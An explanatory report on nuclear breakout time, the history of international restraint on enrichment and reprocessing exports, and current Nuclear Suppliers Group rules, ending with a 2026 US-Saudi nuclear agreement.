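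This does not mean that Iran is a week from a bomb's worth of material today. The Institute for Science and International Security judged that the June 2025 strikes destroyed or disabled all the centrifuges at Iran's three main enrichment sites, leaving "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium there, according to Iran International. US and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March 2026 that the uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had "no plan" to dig it out.

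It is uncertain how many centrifuges survived the bombing. Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so the agency doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran built after that or where they all are. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Doing 126 SWU in a year takes about 126 first-generation centrifuges, or fewer newer ones. The 60 percent uranium would be much less worrying if finishing it took thousands.

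### Plutonium that is already separated

For plutonium, the time depends on whether anyone has already separated it from the spent fuel. A reactor that discharges 20 tonnes of fuel a year produces about 200 kilograms of plutonium in that fuel, or 25 significant quantities. A large reprocessing plant such as Rokkasho, at its expected output of 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, would separate one significant quantity about every eleven hours.

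The 2015 deal covered this route too. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that, as originally designed, could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. Iran agreed to rebuild it to a different design.

Japan's government reported holding about 44.5 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2023. Roughly 8.6 tonnes of this, more than a thousand significant quantities, was in Japan. The rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract. Japan had meant to burn the plutonium in its reactors, but that has gone much more slowly than planned. In 2018 its Atomic Energy Commission said it would not let the total rise above the level at the time, about 47 tonnes.

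The only delay left would be the one to three weeks that the IAEA estimates for turning the plutonium into metal parts. By this measure, Japan has for decades been closer to bomb material than Iran was during most of the years when governments argued about Iranian centrifuges. But inspectors can check the stock in Japan, and a government that took plutonium from it would have to expect them to notice.

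### What breakout time leaves out

To make a bomb, a state with 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium still has to turn the uranium into metal, shape it, and surround it with explosives that compress it evenly. US intelligence estimated in 2015 that Iran would need about a year for these steps, and a State Department official gave the same figure in April 2022. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said "several months", without explaining why his figure was lower. IAEA reports have indicated that Iran has no workable weapon design or suitable detonation system.

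Iran could work on the rest of the weapon while it was enriching uranium, so the slower of the two jobs determines when it would have a weapon. Under the deal, each job would have taken about a year. By 2022 Iran could have made the material in a week, but the rest of the weapon would still have taken about a year, so the total time had barely changed. In 2026 a report based on US intelligence still put Iran nine to 12 months from a weapon, according to JNS' *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon*.

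This is a good reason not to describe a one-week breakout time as being one week from a bomb, but breakout time still matters. Enrichment happens in plants that inspectors know about and, in normal times, visit. Once the uranium has left the plant, the remaining work needs a few small workshops that could be almost anywhere. Other governments therefore have their best chance to notice and respond while the material is still being enriched, and a short breakout time leaves them little time to do so.

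Breakout time also leaves out secret plants, which makes it too reassuring. The one-year estimate under the deal assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but the cap on centrifuges there wouldn't slow down a secret one. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants, though neither they nor the IAEA have publicly described evidence that it was doing so.

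The negotiators knew about these gaps. In 2021 a State Department official called breakout time "a useful metric to help quantify" what the United States wanted from the talks. It suits that purpose because both sides can calculate it from the number of centrifuges and the kilograms of enriched uranium that an agreement allows. An estimate of how quickly Iranian scientists could design a detonator depends on secret intelligence and can't be negotiated in the same way.

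### Does being close to a bomb protect a state?

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without a weapons programme to make bomb material. Some states acquire it as a by-product of their electricity industry. Others acquire it deliberately to keep the option of a bomb open, which scholars call hedging. The political scientist Vipin Narang uses the term "hard hedgers" for states that put many pieces of a weapons programme in place but stop short of building the weapon.

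Latency might help a state because its enemies may leave it alone for fear of pushing it into building a bomb, or because it may be able to extract concessions for agreeing not to build one. But latency could also provoke an attack, since an enemy that expects a bomb soon has a reason to strike before the bomb exists.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach assembled a widely used dataset of the enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries built between 1939 and 2012. It classifies a country with such a plant as latent. They found that latent states were less likely to be the target of military disputes. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded instead that latency brings greater risks, including a higher chance that other countries will apply pressure to stop the programme.

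Countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants also differ from other countries in many other ways. Many are rich, and several, including Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, have the protection of the United States. Few countries would attack them even if they had no such plants. A statistical comparison can adjust for wealth and alliances, but not very precisely with only about thirty countries in the data.

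Fuhrmann also gives three conditions under which latency should deter. The state must be able to produce bomb material, it must have a great deal at stake, and its programme must not be clearly aimed at building weapons. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* tests these conditions on Iran between October 2023 and January 2025, and concludes that Iran arguably met all three but still failed to deter attack.

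For a few months the strategy seemed to work. The United States held back from censuring Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared Iran would respond by enriching more. In March 2024 a Western diplomat called a resolution against Iran "too dangerous". That spring Iranian officials began to threaten openly that they would build a bomb if Israel crossed certain lines. Israel attacked Iranian territory anyway in April and October 2024. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants.

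Iran's leaders seem to have lost faith in the threats well before that. They made fewer threats in late 2024, when the danger of an attack was rising, which suggests they thought the threats were making an attack more likely. Around the same time, Iranian scientists were quietly doing more research relevant to building a weapon, which became a key factor in Israel's decision to strike.

Iran's case is strong evidence that latency doesn't reliably protect a state, but weaker evidence against Fuhrmann's theory. By early 2025 Israel had intelligence about the weapons research and could reasonably believe that the programme was aimed at a bomb, so the third condition no longer held. Iran had also lost most of its other defences within a few months. Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and destroyed Iran's best air defences, and the government of Syria had fallen. An attack that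 had once looked very dangerous for the attacker had become much less so, regardless of Iran's enrichment capacity.

Tristan Volpe's account of leverage fits the Iranian case better. He argues that latency is most useful for bargaining when a state has just become able to produce bomb material. A state with less capability can't convincingly threaten to build a bomb, while a state with much more can easily make the threat but has trouble persuading anyone that it will stop if it gets what it wants. In 2013, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, and it could offer to lengthen that to a year in exchange for sanctions relief, which it obtained. By 2025 its breakout time was less than a week, and it got no comparable deal before the bombing began.

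## How did enrichment and reprocessing come to be singled out?

Supplier governments singled out enrichment and reprocessing between 1974 and 1978. India had just tested a nuclear device made with foreign help, and France and West Germany had agreed to sell such plants to countries that might want a bomb. American officials had made a similar distinction in 1946 but largely abandoned it in the 1950s.

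### "Safe" and "dangerous" activities

The 1946 line came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, then the department's second-ranking official. Its consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they called an activity dangerous if it solved one of a bomb-maker's three main problems: obtaining uranium, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning that material into a weapon. They also counted a plant as dangerous if its operator could convert it to such work with fairly minor changes.

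By this test, uranium mining, enrichment, reprocessing, plutonium-producing reactors and research on atomic explosives were all dangerous. The consultants thought the outlook was "hopeless" if individual countries did these things, even under inspection, so they wanted an international agency to own and run them. Countries and companies could do the rest themselves, including medical work with radioactive tracers and research with small reactors.

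The consultants also wanted to leave some large power reactors in national hands, though they admitted this was a more marginal case. The plan depended on denaturing, in which the agency would mix the fuel with another isotope of the same element to make it unsuitable as an explosive but still usable in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry could not remove the added isotope. For uranium-235 the obvious choice is uranium-238, and the mixture is now called low-enriched uranium. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

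The technical details were secret, and some of the public thought denaturing was a complete solution. In April the State Department (1946) released a clarification of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer. They explained that a country could remove the denaturant with a smaller version of the wartime enrichment facilities at Oak Ridge. Building such a plant and processing enough material would take one to three years, but a country that already had the plant would need only months.

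Denaturing therefore keeps uranium from being used in a bomb only while its holder cannot enrich it, which is why suppliers still sell reactor fuel much more readily than centrifuges. It works less well for plutonium. The closest equivalent to a denaturant is plutonium-240, and reactor-grade plutonium is probably usable in a bomb despite containing it.

The plan would have been difficult in practice. Only the dangerous plants could make fuel for the safe reactors, and the consultants estimated that every kilowatt from safe reactors would require about a kilowatt from dangerous ones, so the international agency would have owned roughly half the world's nuclear power. The United States put a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected it.

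### How reprocessing became ordinary

Without an international agency, the United States relied on secrecy. President Eisenhower gave up much of that secrecy in December 1953, when his "Atoms for Peace" speech offered to share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, describes how the US government then declassified information on atomic energy and companies gradually began to export. The disclosures included reprocessing. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists openly described how to extract plutonium from irradiated fuel.

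This seemed reasonable at the time because engineers thought uranium was scarce and expected the industry to move to breeder reactors, which make more plutonium from uranium-238 than they burn. A breeder programme needs reprocessing to recover that plutonium. In 1956 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission announced a programme to draw private companies into reprocessing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008). For the next twenty years, a government that wanted a reprocessing plant could say it was following American practice.

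Enrichment never became ordinary in the same way. The United States kept its methods secret and sold the enriched uranium instead.

### A list that withheld nothing

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires inspection of exported nuclear equipment but does not list the equipment. A committee of exporting countries under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, published the first such list, called a trigger list, in 1974. A country may supply the nuclear exports on a trigger list only if the recipient accepts IAEA inspection of them.

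The Zangger list included reprocessing plants and enrichment equipment, but under the same terms as reactors. A supplier could sell a complete reprocessing plant to almost anyone, provided inspectors could visit it. The list also left out designs and know-how, because the treaty's article on exports covers only material and equipment, as the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) explains. France, a leading exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and did not belong to the committee. US officials worried that other suppliers would ignore the list if France undercut them.

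### India's test and three contracts

On 18 May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. The reactor was not under IAEA inspection, partly because Canada and India had agreed on the sale before the agency existed. India had separated the plutonium in its own plant, using the kind of chemistry that scientists had made public in the 1950s. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy".

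Inspections might have stopped India from using that reactor for a bomb. They were a less convincing safeguard in the next three cases, because the sellers were offering plants that would produce bomb material, or could easily be made to, even under inspection.

A French company contracted to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant at Chashma that could handle about 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Pakistan had one small power reactor and no obvious civilian need for such a plant. In 1976 President Ford asked Pakistan to give up the purchase and Pakistan refused, according to the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. The French government then looked for a way out of the contract. Stewart dates its decision to cancel to March 1977, although other histories date France's final withdrawal to 1978. By then Pakistan was building centrifuges from designs that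 A. Q. Khan had taken from Urenco, a European enrichment company.

South Korea, which was secretly exploring nuclear weapons, ordered a smaller reprocessing plant from France. The United States protected South Korea and helped finance its reactors, so it had much more influence there than in Pakistan. By early 1976 the French had apparently dropped the sale, according to *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum of the National Security Council*. That October Ford publicly welcomed South Korea's decision to forgo reprocessing.

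The largest contract was West Germany's with Brazil, signed in June 1975. It covered up to eight large power reactors, an enrichment plant, a pilot reprocessing plant, and help with finding uranium and making fuel. Brazil would have acquired the whole fuel cycle in a single purchase. West Germany refused to cancel the contract, but the two countries carried out little of it. Brazil did not start up the first reactor until 2000 and never built the reprocessing plant. The enrichment plant was to use the jet nozzle method, which separates isotopes by blowing gas at high speed along a curved wall, but this used too much electricity to compete with centrifuges.

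The three cases ended differently. American pressure worked on South Korea, France's second thoughts mattered most in Pakistan, and cost and engineering were the main factors in Brazil. No international rule stopped any of the sales.

### The London Club

In August 1974 Kissinger agreed to approach the other main exporters. He chose a small, discreet meeting over a large public conference, and the United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to London. Outsiders called the group the London Club, and it later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

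In its invitation, the US proposed "special restraint" on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. American officials wanted buyers to accept what came to be called full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all their nuclear sites, not only the imported equipment. They also wanted any enrichment or reprocessing plant to have multinational owners, so that no government could easily seize it for weapons.

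It took months to persuade the French to attend. They did not want to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and they feared the others would gang up on them. The Americans could not go ahead without France, because West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, and Japan was unlikely to come otherwise. In April 1975 Kissinger promised the French foreign minister that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. This gave France a veto over new rules and exempted its sale to Pakistan from them.

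The seven governments agreed on the basics at their first meeting later that month. Buyers would have to promise not to make explosives from what they imported, allow the IAEA to inspect it, guard it properly and impose the same conditions if they passed it on. Enrichment and reprocessing were the only subject on which the governments differed considerably, according to the *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* that Kissinger received afterwards. France did not object to multinational ownership, but it would not make sales conditional on full-scope safeguards. West Germany generally supported France. The other suppliers, whatever their own views, would not accept tougher conditions than France would.

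France had a principled reason as well as a commercial one for not demanding full-scope safeguards from every buyer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires these safeguards of countries without nuclear weapons, so the French considered such a demand "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations". France had rejected the treaty as discriminatory and did not want to enforce it on others. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, strongly supported full-scope safeguards and complained to Kissinger about the role of "crass business interests".

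By September the Americans had to decide whether to insist on stricter terms. Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger that the agreement within reach would still permit the German deal with Brazil and the French sales to South Korea and Pakistan. They expected public criticism, because press reports had led people to expect a ban or near-ban. The alternative was to insist on full-scope safeguards, compulsory multinational ownership and a ban on selling the technology to unstable regions. Most of the other suppliers would have supported some of this. But the United States had little leverage over French or West German nuclear exports, it had promised not to isolate France, and a confrontation could have ended the talks. Elliott and Lodal recommended a compromise, and Kissinger approved it.

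The suppliers finished their guidelines at a meeting in November 1975, where they also changed supplier involvement in enrichment and reprocessing plants from a requirement to a recommendation.

### Why "restraint"?

Eight more countries joined over the next two years: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. The guidelines stayed secret until February 1978, when the IAEA published them as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). American officials had been reluctant to publish a text that did not require full-scope safeguards, but the secrecy was making developing countries more suspicious that the group was a cartel.

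The new trigger list covers most of the fuel cycle, including reactors, heavy water, fuel fabrication plants, reprocessing plants and enrichment equipment. Suppliers should export these items only under IAEA inspection. Paragraph 7 singles out the sensitive steps by adding that suppliers should "exercise restraint" when they export plants or know-how for them, or any material that could go into a weapon.

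A supplier that sells an enrichment or reprocessing plant anyway "should encourage recipients to accept" supplier involvement or multinational participation instead of a purely national plant. A country that buys enrichment technology should also agree not to enrich above 20 percent without the supplier's consent.

The American proposal had included the word "restraint" from the beginning. In 1974 it stood for a set of conditions, but the French and West Germans negotiated most of them away, leaving an instruction that each government could interpret for itself. A government that sold a reprocessing plant under inspection could say that it had complied because it had considered the sale carefully. Suppliers did not agree on criteria for such sales until decades later. Each government adopted the guidelines by writing to the IAEA that it would follow them, not by signing a treaty, and any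 amendment needed unanimous consent.

The rules on copying were much more exact. A country that bought a centrifuge plant had to accept inspection of any other centrifuge plant it started up over at least the next 20 years. Suppliers would treat the later plant as using the imported technology, even if the buyer claimed to have invented the design. Similar rules applied to reprocessing plants and to plants that make heavy water, which is used in a kind of reactor that runs on natural uranium.

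This only partly closed the gap left by the Zangger list, which did not cover know-how. The guidelines define technology as "technical data in physical form" and exclude anything already public. Suppliers therefore had no control over a country that built a reprocessing plant from the open literature, without foreign parts or secret drawings. George Vest, the American official who led much of the negotiation, told Kissinger that the guidelines would not prevent "indigenous" development.

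The letters from the fifteen governments differed slightly. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland could not yet apply the technology rules in full because they lacked the necessary laws. Italy said that nothing in the guidelines could limit its rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects peaceful nuclear energy. The Soviet Union and its three allies in the group wanted full-scope safeguards, which put them closer than France or West Germany to the original American position.

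Some suppliers became stricter than the guidelines, which still allowed sales of reprocessing plants. Vest (1976), in *George Vest to the Secretary of State, 'London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting'*, reported that the French supported a moratorium on exports of the sensitive technologies, while the West Germans were uneasy because of Brazil. In December 1976 France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany made a similar announcement the following June. The main sellers had therefore stopped taking new orders before the guidelines were public.

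### The United States gives up reprocessing

It was awkward for the United States to discourage reprocessing abroad while an American company was building a large reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter supplied much of the argument for stopping reprocessing both at home and abroad. In studies for the US government and a widely read 1976 article, *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules*, he pointed out that a country could separate plutonium under inspection, stockpile it and prepare the other parts of a weapon without openly breaking the rules. It would then be days or weeks from a bomb. Even if inspectors detected the final step immediately, there might be too little time for anyone to respond.

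Wohlstetter also argued that countries would lose little by giving up reprocessing, because plutonium fuel cost more than fresh uranium fuel. His case depended on this; if reactors were soon going to need plutonium, as most engineers had assumed since the 1950s, denying countries reprocessing would also deny them much of nuclear power.

Ford accepted the main conclusion on 28 October 1976, five days before he lost the presidential election to Jimmy Carter. In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (Ford, 1976), he announced that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as a "necessary and inevitable step" and would delay it at home. He called on all countries to stop exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology for at least three years. In return, suppliers would guarantee fuel to countries that did without the sensitive steps.

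That guarantee was not very solid at the time. Ford acknowledged in the same statement that American enrichment capacity had been fully committed since mid-1974, so the United States could not accept new orders. He asked Congress for the authority to expand that capacity.

Carter went further in April 1977. In *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*, he deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, withdrew federal support from Barnwell and postponed commercial breeder reactors. He also continued the existing embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. President Reagan lifted the domestic ban in 1981, but Barnwell's owners halted the project that year after concluding that reprocessing was commercially impracticable. Their decision is decent evidence for the economic half of Wohlstetter's argument, at least in a country with plenty of uranium.

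The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 turned part of the policy into law. Buyers of American nuclear fuel now needed US permission to reprocess it, even in a plant with no US involvement. The act also made full-scope safeguards a condition of US exports, a requirement the London talks had failed to set for all suppliers.

The law was difficult to apply to allies. The United States had no such veto over reprocessing in its agreement with Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation. The law would eventually have required Carter to cut off supplies, so in February 1980 he signed an order that allowed trade to continue for another year. Later presidents kept renewing the exemption until the end of 1995. The countries it covered included France and Britain, which had the largest reprocessing businesses outside the Soviet Union.

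Many buyers saw the new conditions as a threat to their fuel supply. In 1977 Canada withheld uranium it had already contracted to sell to Japan and others. Neff and Jacoby (1979), in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a study for the US Department of Energy, warned that such insecurity gave countries a reason to build their own enrichment and reprocessing plants. They thought an immediate shortage unlikely, since most major nuclear countries could run their reactors for three to six years without uranium deliveries. The greater worry was whether a government planning reactors for the next two decades could trust a supplier that might change the terms.

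### The evaluation that did not agree

Carter had proposed an international study of alternative fuel cycles. The study, called the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), began in Washington in October 1977 with 40 countries represented. The United States hoped it would build agreement that reactors could run without separated plutonium. Over two years, its eight working groups held 61 meetings with 519 experts from 46 countries, according to *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980).

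The evaluation also gave governments a reason to postpone the argument over full-scope safeguards. Joseph Nye, Carter's senior official on the subject, told Stewart that it had in effect shelved the question. France opposed further meetings of the suppliers, and after September 1977 the full group did not meet again until 1991.

The findings gave the Americans only part of what they wanted. In the *INFCE Status Report* (1979), US officials listed the gains and losses. On the positive side, the experts accepted that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors had only marginal economic advantages and that reprocessing did not make waste disposal easier. They also played down developing countries' need for reprocessing and agreed to lower the enrichment of research reactor fuel. But the officials thought the evaluation exaggerated the future growth of nuclear power, underestimated how much uranium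 would be available, overstated the economic case for breeders and minimised the risks of plutonium fuel.

The disagreement was largely about forecasts. If nuclear power grew quickly and uranium ran short, breeders would be economical and every large nuclear country would need reprocessing. After the 1973 oil crisis, countries with little fuel of their own, such as France and Japan, had good reason to take that possibility seriously. But nuclear power grew much more slowly than in the evaluation's forecasts and uranium stayed plentiful, so the Americans were closer to the truth.

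They had less success finding a safer technology. Stewart concludes that the evaluation showed there were no "technical fixes" for proliferation, which was similar to what Manhattan Project scientists had warned about denaturing in 1946. Supporters of reprocessing read the results as an endorsement, and some wrongly claimed that the United States shared it. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted a reply for the commissioners to use, as Hanrahan explained in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*.

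France, Britain and Japan continued reprocessing. France and Britain also sold it as a service, so a foreign customer could acquire separated plutonium without buying a plant.

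## How does restraint on transfers work now, and is it holding?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from 15 countries in 1978 to 48. It now lists conditions that a country should meet before any member sells it an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The conditions are much more precise than the original call for "restraint", but they are still voluntary. In July 2026 the United States, which had led the effort to write them, signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could lead to an enrichment plant on looser terms.

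### What a buyer has to show

The suppliers closed one large gap in 1992 by making full-scope safeguards a general requirement for nuclear exports. France had rejected that condition in 1975. In 2011, the suppliers rewrote the rules for the sensitive steps. After the discovery of several secret nuclear facilities, the United States led that effort for about a decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026).

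The current text is the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). Members should not authorise a sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer meets six criteria:

- It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it.
- It has no serious breach of its IAEA safeguards agreement pending before the agency's Board.
- It follows the group's guidelines itself, and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
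- It has signed an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, guarantees permanent IAEA safeguards and restricts resale.
- It has agreed to standards for guarding the plant.
- It has accepted international safety standards and conventions.

The buyer must also have an Additional Protocol in force. Until then, the guidelines accept a country that applies other suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional arrangement that the IAEA's Board has approved. This exception suits Argentina and Brazil, which have no Additional Protocol but inspect each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency.

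A supplier should consult the other members about the terms of a transfer before it begins, but it does not need their agreement. It can also weigh "any relevant factors" at its own discretion, so it may refuse a buyer that meets every criterion.

None of the 2011 criteria concerns whether the buyer needs the plant, though that was the obvious doubt about Pakistan's order in the 1970s. A country with no reactors could satisfy them.

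### Plants that the buyer cannot copy

For enrichment, the guidelines add black-box supply, a way of selling a plant without the technology behind it. The supplier makes and installs the centrifuges but keeps the designs and manufacturing methods to itself. The buyer feeds in uranium gas and collects the enriched product. It receives enough information to run the plant safely and satisfy its regulators, but not enough to build another.

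The supplier should also seek a legally binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20 percent, and should design the plant to make higher enrichment as difficult as practicable. The black-box rules apply in full to methods that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Companies developing newer methods together have more freedom until they are about to deploy a prototype. Reprocessing, whose basic chemistry has been public since 1955, has no equivalent rule.

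Black-box supply already works commercially. The French company Orano enriches uranium with centrifuges from a manufacturer it owns jointly with Urenco, and Orano does not have the technology to make them itself. Urenco runs a plant in New Mexico on similar terms. But France and the United States have had nuclear weapons for decades and have little reason to take the machines apart, so these cases provide little evidence of how the arrangement would work with a buyer that wanted to copy the centrifuges.

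A black box also would not stop a government from seizing the plant and running it. The government might struggle to replace broken centrifuges, but the centrifuges in a commercial-size plant would only have to last a few weeks to produce enough material for a bomb.

### Why the group cannot do more

Each government carries out the guidelines through its own export laws and decides for itself whether a particular sale complies. The group has no inspectors or court and cannot fine a member. If a buyer breaks its promises, members should consult and consider suspending supplies, but each government makes the final decision.

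Any change still requires unanimous consent, so the rules have to be acceptable to the least willing member, as they had to be to France in 1975. A binding treaty would be even harder to agree on, because governments would give up control over their own exports and many buyers would see it as an attack on their rights.

Powerful members can also obtain exceptions. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards, even though India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China has built several power reactors in Pakistan since joining the group in 2004, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. Other members objected but could not stop the work. Both cases involved reactors and fuel, and the 2011 criteria still bar transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India and Pakistan because neither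 belongs to the treaty.

### What buyers get instead

Under the guidelines, suppliers should help other countries buy fuel on the international market. But four companies, Urenco, Orano, Russia's Rosatom and China's CNNC, do nearly all commercial enrichment. A country that will not buy from Russia or China, or that fears American or European sanctions, may have only two realistic suppliers.

A country can also own part of a plant abroad, and two European companies provided early models. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco by treaty in 1970. The partners share the technology and supervise the company together, which makes it hard for one of them to use a plant for military purposes without the others noticing. But sharing technology also gives more people access to it, which is how A. Q. Khan got Urenco's designs.

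Eurodif, founded in 1973, kept the technology under French control. Belgium, Italy, Spain and other partners invested in a plant in southern France and received a share of its output. This protected the technology better but left the partners dependent on France. Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10 percent in 1975 and lent money to build the plant. After the 1979 revolution Iran cancelled its purchases, and when it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. Iranian officials have cited the episode as proof that Iran needs its own plant. Iran was partly responsible for the breakdown, but its experience shows that the reliability of a share in a foreign plant depends on relations with the host government.

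A third option is the IAEA's fuel bank, which opened in 2019 at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposed it, and the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. A country can buy from the bank at market prices if its normal supply has been cut off for political reasons. It must have full-scope safeguards and be in good standing with the inspectors, but it does not have to give up its right to enrich.

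The bank holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. That contains about 61 tonnes of uranium, roughly three years' supply for one large reactor. A country with six such reactors would use it up in six months. The material would still have to go to a factory that makes fuel for that type of reactor, and the bank does not guarantee that step. The bank could help a country with one or two reactors keep them running during a dispute with a supplier, but it could not replace a major supplier for long.

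### Haves and have-nots

Many developing countries object that these rules divide the world into states that may make nuclear fuel and states that must buy it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already separates the five countries it allows to keep nuclear weapons from all the others. The suppliers' rules add a second division that is not in the treaty, and most of the countries that already have enrichment plants helped write them.

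The two sides read the treaty differently. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Arab Gulf states, holds that every party may enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for civilian purposes under IAEA safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has long argued that the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy includes neither step.

Suppliers can defend their rules without settling whether countries have a right to enrich, because such a right would not oblige anyone to sell them an enrichment plant. The guidelines state that every country that meets the criteria is eligible for enrichment technology, and that the black-box rules may not override its treaty rights. Suppliers also point out that buyers can get nuclear electricity without owning an enrichment plant.

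This is a good answer for a country that only wants affordable fuel. It is less convincing on fairness, because suppliers ask newcomers to accept conditions that some existing enrichers do not meet. Brazil, for example, enriches uranium without an Additional Protocol. It can do so because it developed its own centrifuges, and the suppliers' rules cover only what countries sell to each other.

### The "gold standard"

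The United States can ask for more than the group does. Under Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, a country needs a formal agreement before it can buy American reactors or fuel. The agreement must give the United States a veto over enriching or reprocessing the nuclear material it covers, but the law does not require the partner to give up enrichment or reprocessing altogether.

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised not to enrich or reprocess on its territory and accepted the Additional Protocol. American officials began to call these terms the "gold standard". The UAE has since built four large power reactors, bought from South Korea, and runs them on imported fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, a programme without enrichment or reprocessing generally poses little proliferation risk.

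Few others have followed. Of the 26 such agreements that the United States has in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026). Countries with larger nuclear industries or more choice of suppliers had less reason to accept it. The UAE's agreement also lets it seek a revision if the United States gives a neighbour better terms.

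Menton notes that the United States has required new partners to adopt the Additional Protocol since George W. Bush's presidency, and that only two existing partners, Argentina and Brazil, have not adopted it. FDD (2026) counts 51 partner countries with the protocol in force. This is more than the 26 agreements because a single agreement covers all members of the European Union's nuclear organisation.

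### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia refused both parts of the gold standard for more than a decade. It has no power reactor, and its one research reactor has no fuel. It plans to build two large power reactors near its border with Qatar and the UAE. In 2023 its energy minister said the country wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including uranium enriched for export. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible".

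The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, and his Saudi counterpart finished signing the agreement on 22 July 2026. The administration sent the text to Congress on 24 August, after which the Arms Control Association (2026), which campaigns against the agreement, published a detailed analysis.

The agreement begins with a two-year joint study of enrichment and conversion, and does not itself send enrichment equipment to Saudi Arabia. After the study, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing. Enrichment would be limited to 5 percent at first, and the two governments could raise the limit to 20 percent after a second study.

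Even the first limit is higher than the one in the 2015 deal with Iran, and uranium at 20 percent needs little further work to become weapons-grade. A plant big enough to fuel both planned Saudi reactors would do at least 210,000 SWU of enrichment work a year, enough for almost forty significant quantities.

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA would carry it out once its Board approved it. Inspectors could visit sites of US-Saudi cooperation with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. Saudi Arabia would have to describe the buildings and activities at these sites and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Grossi, the IAEA's head, called the measures "added layers of very stringent verification".

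Those layers cover only the listed sites. Inspectors would not have the access that the protocol gives to undeclared locations, or to any workshop where Saudi engineers tested centrifuges without uranium. If a visit left a question unanswered, the two governments would have to consult the agency about how to resolve it, but Saudi Arabia would not have to open another site. This is a serious weakness, since ordinary inspections missed secret work in Iraq, which is why the IAEA created the protocol.

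The table compares the main supplier guidelines with the position in Saudi Arabia.

| Supplier guideline | Saudi Arabia in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treaty membership and compliance | A member, with no evidence of a violation |
| Effective export controls | No comprehensive controls, according to the US government's own assessment |
| Additional Protocol or an equivalent | No protocol; extra inspections only at sites of US-Saudi cooperation |
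| No enrichment above 20 percent | 5 percent at first, possibly 20 percent later |
| A plant that the buyer cannot copy | No transfer of secret design data |
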